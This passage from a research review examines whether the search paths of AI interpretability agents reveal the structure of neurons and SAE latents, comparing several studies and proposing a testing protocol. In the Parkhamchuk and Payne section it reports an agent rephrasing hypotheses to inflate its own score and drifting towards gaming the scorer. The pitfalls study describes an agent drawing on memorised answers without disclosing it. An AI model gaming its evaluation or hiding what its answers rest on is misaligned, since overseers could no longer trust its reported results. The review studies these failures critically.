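Luck also affects when a search ends. A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 0.75 has a 25% chance of getting at least 20 of 24 tests right, which meets the accuracy threshold in InterpAgent's published prompt. Over the three iterations the prompt allows, the chance that at least one such hypothesis passes is 57%. Two latents that are equally hard to describe could easily have paths of different lengths by chance alone.

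DAFI, Liu and colleagues' agent, also returns its best round. Across 100 latents, its combined score on matching prompts and near misses rose from 82.1% for the initial hypotheses to 91.4% after refinement. Some of that increase probably comes from selection, because the agent chooses a round partly by this score. Selection is unlikely to explain all of it, since DAFI usually needs only a few rounds and each repair targets a specific failure.

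On the same measure, SAGE's final descriptions scored 78.3%, lower than DAFI's hypotheses before any refinement. How an agent uses its first evidence can therefore matter as much as the search that follows, and comparing only final scores would not show this.

### When refinement makes an explanation worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne expected an agent to fix the faults of one-shot explanation. They began with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring one-shot explanations, and checked its explanations of 50 latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They judged 19 of the explanations faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of latents that seemed better described by their effect on the output, three were hard to read, and two were wrong.

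They then gave an agent tools to address each kind of fault. It could write texts that should activate the latent, texts that should not, pairs that differed in one element, and difficult cases meant to break its hypothesis. It could also look at weaker activations, amplify the latent to observe the effect on the output, and score its explanation during the search. For comparison, interpretability experts wrote their own explanations after testing prompts and amplifying latents by hand. The table gives the average scores on 27 latents. The similarity score compares the meaning of the explanation with the meaning of the texts.

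| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity | Average | Latents on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (one-shot) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent was no better than Delphi on average, although it cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent. It did fix some of Delphi's mistakes, such as a latent that Delphi had described as responding to the preposition "on" and that the agent correctly linked to words related to television.

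The search paths show that in several runs the agent reached a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it, and finished with a worse one. Some runs were as long as 350,000 tokens, and early findings got lost among later ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne added a tool for saving observations and recalling them before the final answer, and it consistently helped.

The agent also rephrased hypotheses to raise its own score. The run with 45 rephrasings would look like an exceptionally long search if one counted its hypotheses, but the rephrasings contain no new evidence about what activates the latent. With so many attempts, even the 2% gain may be luck.

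Chasing the score also affected which tools the agent used. It seldom amplified latents, because describing their effect on the output does not raise the detection or fuzzing score. A latent may therefore still have an interesting effect on the output even if the path contains no such tests. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised their instructions, the agent's explanations became more like Delphi's, which the scoring favoured. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation eventually did better than both Delphi and the agent. This kind of selection inflates the best score, and Parkhamchuk and Payne describe their own approaches as drifting towards gaming the scoring method.

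The experts' low scores are a reason to doubt the scoring, because the judge model seems to have trouble with detailed explanations. The experts did almost as well as the others on similarity of meaning, which doesn't require a judge to apply the explanation as a rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the explanations for both automated methods and also served as the judge, so it may have found explanations in its own style easier to use. The study is therefore better evidence about what the agent did than about whether its explanations were worse.

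### What an unsettled search means

Some searches never settle on an explanation. The agent rejects every hypothesis, keeps switching between subjects, or runs out of attempts. The unit may have no short description, perhaps because it is polysemantic, or it may have one that the explainer failed to find.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's results seem to support the first explanation. They grouped the 27 latents by the share of each latent's total activation that came from its most common token. A latent that fires almost entirely on one word has a high share.

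| Share from the most common token | Latents | Best of the three | Agent | Delphi | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 70.0% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 89.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 79.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 67.0% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 76.7% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 59.5% |

The best score fell from 91.6% to 76.7% as the activations spread over more tokens, and all three methods did worse on the most spread-out latents than on the most concentrated ones. Across latents, the agent's scores correlated with Delphi's at 0.81. Delphi is a one-shot method without the agent's bad habits, yet it tended to have trouble with the same latents, which suggests that those habits were not the main cause of the failures.

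However, these results do not show that the difficult latents were polysemantic. A latent for text in French would fire on thousands of different tokens and still respond to one feature. The scoring may also be responsible, since a judge can apply "the phrase 'so far'" by looking for two words, whereas a description of grammar or style takes more interpretation. Parkhamchuk and Payne call their results weak evidence that the quality of SAE latents is the limiting factor. That seems right, especially since three of the four groups had only five latents.

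In *Multi-Shot AutoInterp*, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) suspected that some latents seem uninterpretable because researchers usually ask for an explanation in a single pass. Their agents instead formed hypotheses, tested them on new text and revised them. On latents that were difficult to interpret, this gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing automated methods. One latent that had seemed opaque turned out to fire on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. Maher and colleagues conclude that such latents may be understandable if the explainer takes more than one pass.

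These two results conflict less than they appear to. The 7.7% improvement shows that a better search can solve part of the problem, but much of it remains. Whether the figure is relative or in percentage points, it would raise an accuracy of 70% to no more than 78%. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent failed to beat Delphi on the most spread-out latents, but it ran on a small model and spent much of its effort on rephrasing, so a better search might still succeed.

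Studies that kept the units the same and changed the explainer provide more direct evidence. Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers that implement known programs, with 163 components whose roles can be read from the program. These components can therefore be described, even when a search fails to settle on a description. All four language models left some components unresolved after three hypotheses, and the number varied considerably between models.

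The explainers also failed for different reasons. GPT-5.4's main problem was faulty code, whereas Qwen-3-Coder went wrong earlier in the search. Annotators gave Qwen-3-Coder's test plans an average of 0.71 out of 2, compared with 1.71 for GPT-5.4's, and 41% of its hypotheses followed fully from what it had observed. In one case it hypothesized that a component transformed each token, then planned an experiment that tested no part of that hypothesis. The components belonged to small, artificial models, so the same explainers might fail for different reasons on a latent in a large language model.

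DAFI provides a similar comparison for latents. Once the agent had accumulated skills, it succeeded on most of the 50 test latents that it had failed on before, so the latents alone cannot explain those failures. It may have learned what kind of description passes, but it also learned better ways to collect evidence.

On balance, the evidence that unsettled searches come from the explainer is stronger, because HyVE and DAFI left the units unchanged. Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison suggests that some latents are harder to explain than others, but the scoring could also account for the difference. An unsettled search can still be evidence of polysemanticity if it happens more often with polysemantic units than with monosemantic ones. Suppose an explainer fails to settle on 80% of polysemantic latents and 40% of monosemantic ones. A failure then doubles the odds that the latent is polysemantic.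 If faulty code and weak tests raise the failure rate on monosemantic latents to 70%, a failure raises those odds by only about 14%. The same path can therefore be much weaker evidence from one explainer than from another, and judging its strength requires measuring how often each explainer fails on units that have a simple description.

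## Tests that separate the model's structure from the searcher's behaviour

To find out how much of a search path comes from the explainer, researchers need units whose structure they know without an explainer's search. They can restrict explanations to a form simple enough for a computer to find the best one, or build artificial units with a known structure.

### A search through logical formulas

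Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for explanations without using a language model. They studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. Each explanation is a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The formulas draw on 1,105 concepts whose locations people had already marked in a large set of images.

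A neuron in this kind of network has an activation at every position in an image. Mu and Andreas counted it as firing only where its activation was in its top 0.5%. If $F$ is the set of pixels where the neuron fires and $L$ is the set of pixels that fit the formula, the formula's score is the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|F \cup L|}$$

The score penalises formulas that are too narrow or too broad. A formula scores 0.5 if it covers half of $F$ and nothing else, or if it covers all of $F$ and an equal number of pixels outside it.

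The search is a beam search with a beam size of ten. It starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each with another concept, using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one neuron, it rose from 0.05 for the best single concept, "bullring", to 0.17 for a longer formula that covered many kinds of sports fields but excluded football fields. Some improvement is almost guaranteed, because raising the limit adds longer formulas without removing short ones. An IoU of 0.099 is also low, because about 90% of the pixels in either set belong to only one of them.

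Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 28 had formulas that combined concepts with no obvious connection. For example, one formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the neuron detects vertical rails, and the dataset had no label for those. A search whose vocabulary lacks the right concept can therefore make a unit look polysemantic.

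### What beam search misses

Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards all but a few candidates at every step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents an algorithm that is certain to find it. The algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that each partial formula could reach with further concepts. If one formula's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the algorithm can discard the first without trying its extensions. The guarantee applies to formulas of a fixed maximum length, typically three concepts, built up one concept at a time. On a dataset with many overlapping concepts, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search.

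La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two methods on three image classifiers. The third column below follows from their breakdown of the differences, and the last two columns cover only the neurons whose formulas differed.

| Network | Beam search gave a different formula | Its formula had a lower IoU | Average IoU, beam search | Average IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
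| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The differences in IoU are small, but the formulas can have very different meanings. Most of the differing pairs used different concepts, and these cases often involved AND or AND NOT. This is probably because the search drops concepts early if they score poorly alone, even when they match the neuron well in combination. Other pairs used the same concepts in a different arrangement. For one neuron, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white" (IoU 0.036), while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink" (IoU 0.040). The first implies that the neuron responds to sinks only if they are white, and the second that it responds to sinks of any colour.

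Beam search can introduce false structure even when it loses no accuracy. For another neuron it found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal algorithm found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two have the same IoU because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. La Rosa and Gilpin say the formulas differ because beam search cannot backtrack. After joining "ball pit" and "flower", it could only apply the exception to both, although the evidence for the exception came from flowers alone.

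La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula, but the two have the same IoU, so the score cannot justify that choice. The formulas make opposite predictions about a ball pit in a dining room, and only an image of one could show which is right. A language-model explainer can make the same mistake. If its hypothesis is "recipes or legal text" and it finds that the latent does not fire on a recipe in verse, it might add "except in verse" to the whole hypothesis without testing any legal text in verse. Unlike beam search on a fixed dataset, though, it can write the missing example and test it.

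Computing the best formula lets researchers measure the effect of the search. They could run several search methods on one neuron with the same images and concepts, and any difference between the answers would come from the methods. However, the best formula is only the best match to one dataset in one vocabulary, so it may still describe the neuron poorly.

### Units with planted structure

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) took the other approach in *FIND* and built more than 2,000 functions with known behaviour. An explainer can run a function on any inputs it chooses and must then describe what the function does. Two hundred of the functions imitate neurons that respond to words. Of these, 140 respond to a single concept, such as road transport, and 60 respond to either of two concepts, such as "time and duration" or "winter sports".

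Each of the 200 functions is the language model Vicuna-13B, instructed to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if not. The function's output is the probability of a 1. For the single-concept functions, the output averaged 0.85 for words that people associated with the concept and 0.08 for words associated with other concepts. The planted structure is therefore fairly reliable.

Other functions in FIND perform a task but have a planted exception. One returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. The exception resembles the gap that absorption leaves in a general latent.

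Schwettmann and colleagues compared three ways of producing a description. An agent could search on its own, a model could write a description from ten fixed examples, or an agent could start from those examples and then search. These are the success rates on the functions that imitate neurons, where guessing would give about 0.33:

| Model | Search alone | Fixed examples | Examples, then search |
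|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The functions were the same in every column, so the low scores for search alone came from the searcher. The agents often began with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds only to arachnids. Two relevant examples fixed most of this problem for GPT-4, and further searching added nothing. Searching did help on functions that map one thing to another, such as countries to capitals, where GPT-4 scored 0.74 from examples alone and 0.92 when it could also run tests. Across the whole benchmark, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

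An explainer can score well on a two-concept function after finding only one of the concepts. To score a description, a judge model reads it and picks which of three words the function responds to. Suppose a description names only one concept, and half of the tests cover each. The judge would get the tests on the named concept right and guess on the others, for an expected score of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.67$, twice the chance level. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest scoring whether explainers identify each component of a composed function, but leave this as an extension.

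Schwettmann and colleagues report one property of the search paths, their average length. GPT-4 interacted with a function 4.1 times on average, GPT-3.5 2.1 times, and the Llama-2 models 1.4 times. The Llama-2 models often made up a function's output instead of running it. All the models studied the same benchmark, so these differences reflect the explainer. Schwettmann and colleagues do not use path length to distinguish functions with one concept from those with two.

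*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test with images. The agent, MAIA, runs on GPT-4V and can look up the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images and edit existing ones. The test used 85 synthetic neurons built from an object detector. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

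Human judges saw each neuron's true label and two descriptions, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to one from MILAN, a one-shot method, 73% of the time. For the quarter of the neurons that human experts had also described, they preferred MAIA's description to the expert's 53% of the time. These figures combine all three types of neuron, so we can't tell from them how often MAIA missed a second concept.

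MAIA's instructions could also lead the agent to miss a second concept that a neuron responds to. They tell the agent to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than in earlier experiments. If a neuron responds strongly to trains and weakly to instruments, the agent might find the trains first and then leave instruments out of its hypothesis. The agent also chooses which results to save, and it cannot use unsaved results later, so its log may be incomplete. Even a saved result can be misleading, because the image editor sometimes fails to remove an object that the agent tried to replace.

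FIND and MAIA score only the final descriptions. Khan and colleagues come closer to scoring the path, since annotators rated whether each step of HyVE's searches on components with known roles was sound. But they did not test whether the path could predict a component's structure, and no published study appears to have tested this with planted features.

### Memory and noise

Published analyses of real networks can also serve as known answers, though less certain ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* uses six such analyses to evaluate an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.1. The study covers attention heads and other circuit components, so its results may not carry over to neurons or latents.

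The agent used an average of 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 iterations to describe each component. Its descriptions matched the published ones about as well as those of a one-shot version, which received the results of a fixed set of experiments in a single prompt. Haklay and colleagues still see an advantage in the agent being able to test whether a hypothesis generalises, but comparing final descriptions doesn't measure this.

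The agent may also have already known some of the answers. One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about this circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the attention heads by number and described their roles. During the searches it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terminology. A reader of the search path would have seen no sign that the agent might be relying on memory.

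The published answers can be wrong too. An earlier study had described one attention head as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them, so an agent that disagreed with the published description might have been right.

To find out whether the agent used its experimental results, the researchers mixed them with randomly rearranged versions:

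$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{permuted}$$

Accuracy hardly changed until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, then fell substantially. The one-shot version followed the same pattern. Because $\alpha$ is a weight, not the share of results replaced, much information can survive at 0.7. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the same name in ten different prompts. After mixing, the name still receives at least 27% in every prompt, while the largest value, about 63%, usually appears elsewhere. If the rearrangement differs from prompt to prompt, the consistent 27% would still reveal what the head attends to.

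The drop in accuracy at high noise shows that the agent did not simply recite what it remembered. Memory could still have helped, for example by suggesting which roles to consider before the experiments narrowed them down. The stable accuracy at lower noise could come from memory or from the surviving signal. The test also measures only the accuracy of the final answer, and a search path could depend heavily on the experimental results yet be useless for predicting polysemanticity.

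Results also varied between runs. Haklay and colleagues grouped the components by their descriptions and checked the groups by swapping the weights of attention heads. Swapping two heads that do the same job should hardly change the model's output. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads behaved more like others in their own group than like heads in other groups. For a circuit that predicts acronyms, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but the best scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the human experts' grouping. Someone who saw only one run might conclude that the agent had found real structure, or that it had found none.

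### Is the explainer or the latent at fault?

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to separate bad explanations from bad latents. Their system shows an expert 20 texts that activate a latent, sampled across the range of activation, along with explanations from three language models and their scores. The expert assigns the latent to one of five categories. Once the expert has categorized enough latents, a classifier assigns the rest.

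Three experts used the system on all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The ranges below cover their three sets of results.

| Category | What is at fault | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | 7,319–8,403 |
| No coherent pattern in the examples | The SAE | 7,123–7,613 |
| One concept split arbitrarily between two latents | The SAE | 18–57 |
| Explanations miss a pattern in spelling or word form | The explainer | 70–1,187 |
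| Explanations miss a topic or context | The explainer | 243–731 |

By these counts, 84–90% of the failures are due to the SAE. But each expert personally assigned a final category to only 85–106 latents, and the classifier's labels were much worse than the experts'. One author, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, prepared reference labels for 233 latents. The experts' own labels scored 0.60–0.65 against this reference, using F1 averaged over the five categories, while the classifier's scored 0.23–0.29. Combining the judgements of all three experts gave 0.62, mostly because this replaced the classifier's labels with human ones. The reference set contains many difficult cases, which probably lowers the classifier's score, but the exact percentages are still not very reliable.

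Experts also assign the category for latents with no coherent pattern by elimination, when the examples seem unrelated and the explainers disagree. Polysemantic latents could fit that description, as could latents best described by their effect on the output, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both may need their own categories. A latent with a subtle pattern that everyone missed would end up there too. One expert wanted to type in new text to see whether a latent would fire, but the system did not allow it. An explainer's tests could show whether an apparently incoherent latent responds reliably to any of the proposed patterns.

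DECODE is more convincing on arbitrary splits because it compares latents in pairs. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". Another fired on "state" alone. Each explanation was accurate, and the expert noticed the fault only after reading the two side by side. This looks very much like absorption. By default, however, the system examines only pairs of latents whose decoder directions have a similarity of at least 0.40, so it may miss cases where the absorbing latent carries only a small part of the general direction.

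The order in which people look at evidence may also affect their judgement. In the study, one expert read the explainers' shared descriptions before the activating texts and later reversed three judgements. The other two formed their own ideas first and did not have this problem. Someone who already knows what a dictionary contains could be similarly tempted to find signs of it in a search path.

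### A protocol for testing search paths

These studies suggest how to test whether a search path can predict a unit's structure, but no one has yet carried out the whole procedure.

| Step | Confound it removes | Result that would count against the path |
|---|---|---|
| Run each explainer several times on each unit | Chance differences between runs | Paths for the same unit differ as much as paths for different units |
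| Use several explainer models | The habits of one model | The predicted structure depends on which model ran the search |
| Replace the measured activations with random ones | Patterns the explainer produces for any unit | The paths have the same numbers of revisions and accepted hypotheses as before |
| Compare polysemantic units with matched monosemantic ones | Differences in how often or how broadly units fire | The two groups have similar paths |
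| Check the hypotheses on fresh inputs | Lucky tests and hypotheses that suit only the explainer's own texts | Accepted hypotheses fail, or leave many activating texts unexplained |
| Predict the structure before inspecting the dictionary | Hindsight | The predictions are no better than those made without the path |

Repeated runs matter most when the paths are noisy. Suppose the number of accepted hypotheses has a variance of 1 between units and 3 between runs on the same unit. With one run per unit, only a quarter of the variation in the counts comes from differences between units. Averaging ten runs per unit raises this to about 77%. Averaging does not remove a bias that affects every run, so the protocol also needs different explainers. Different explainers may still share biases, such as the preference for positive tests, so agreement between them is not conclusive.

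For the random-activation step, the system could draw each activation at random from the unit's usual range and store it, so that repeating a text gives the same value. The initial examples need random activations too, or they will reveal what the unit responds to. Replacing the real activations completely is better than mixing them with random ones, since a mixture can leave a recoverable signal. If the explainer still accepts two hypotheses for a typical unit with random activations, then two accepted hypotheses are not evidence of polysemanticity. If it doesn't, the test shows only that the search path responds to the activations. Random activations cannot stand in for a polysemantic unit, because they have no simple explanation and a polysemantic unit has two.

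Matched controls can help separate the model's structure from the searcher's behaviour. A researcher could make a polysemantic unit by adding the activations of two latents, for example one for recipes and one for legal text, and compare the explainer's search path for that unit with its path for a control. The control should be a latent with a single clear meaning that fires about as often as the combined unit and on a similar variety of tokens. Otherwise, a difference between the paths might show only that the combined unit fires more often or is harder to describe. The original latents should come from a newly trained dictionary, so that the explainer cannot have memorised published labels for them.

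The researcher also needs to choose the original latents without relying on the searches under test. One option is the polysemanticity score in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). To compute it, the researcher clusters a unit's activating examples into two groups and measures how much the groups differ in meaning. Latents with low scores would be candidates for single-feature units, although someone should still check them by hand.

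Fresh inputs should include ordinary texts that activate the unit, so that they test coverage as well as precision. Rott Shaham and colleagues combined the test prompts from MAIA, MILAN and the human experts into one set for each neuron. If one description mentioned only trains and another mentioned dogs, the prompts about dogs could show that the first was incomplete. Similarly, a researcher could test each run's hypotheses on the texts from all the other runs.

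For a fair comparison, the last step needs three sets of predictions. The first would use the full path. The second would use the same test texts and activations in random order, without the hypotheses or verdicts. The third would use only the one-shot description and the top-activating examples. If the first two sets are equally accurate, the order of the hypotheses adds nothing, as the likelihood argument implies for a complete log. If the third is just as accurate, the search was unnecessary for making these predictions.

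Splitting and absorption depend on other latents, so testing for them requires a different kind of prediction. After reading the search path for the "can't" latent, a researcher might predict that a smaller dictionary has one latent for all negative contractions. They would make the same kind of prediction for latents whose paths don't narrow, then check several dictionaries. If broader latents turn up equally often for both groups, a narrowing path is not a sign of splitting.

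Input tests cannot distinguish a latent produced by splitting from one that is simply narrow if the two have identical activations on every text. If predictions from input tests distinguished such latents better than chance, information about the answer must have leaked into the search.

Part of this protocol could begin with existing data, because Schwettmann and colleagues have published the full dialogues from FIND, including those for the 140 single-concept and 60 two-concept functions. A researcher could remove the true labels and try to identify the two-concept functions from the paths. With this many functions, random guessing would give an AUC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of cases, so a result of 0.70 would be clear evidence that the paths contain some information. It would not show that the order of the hypotheses matters. The explainers in FIND are also several generations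 old now.
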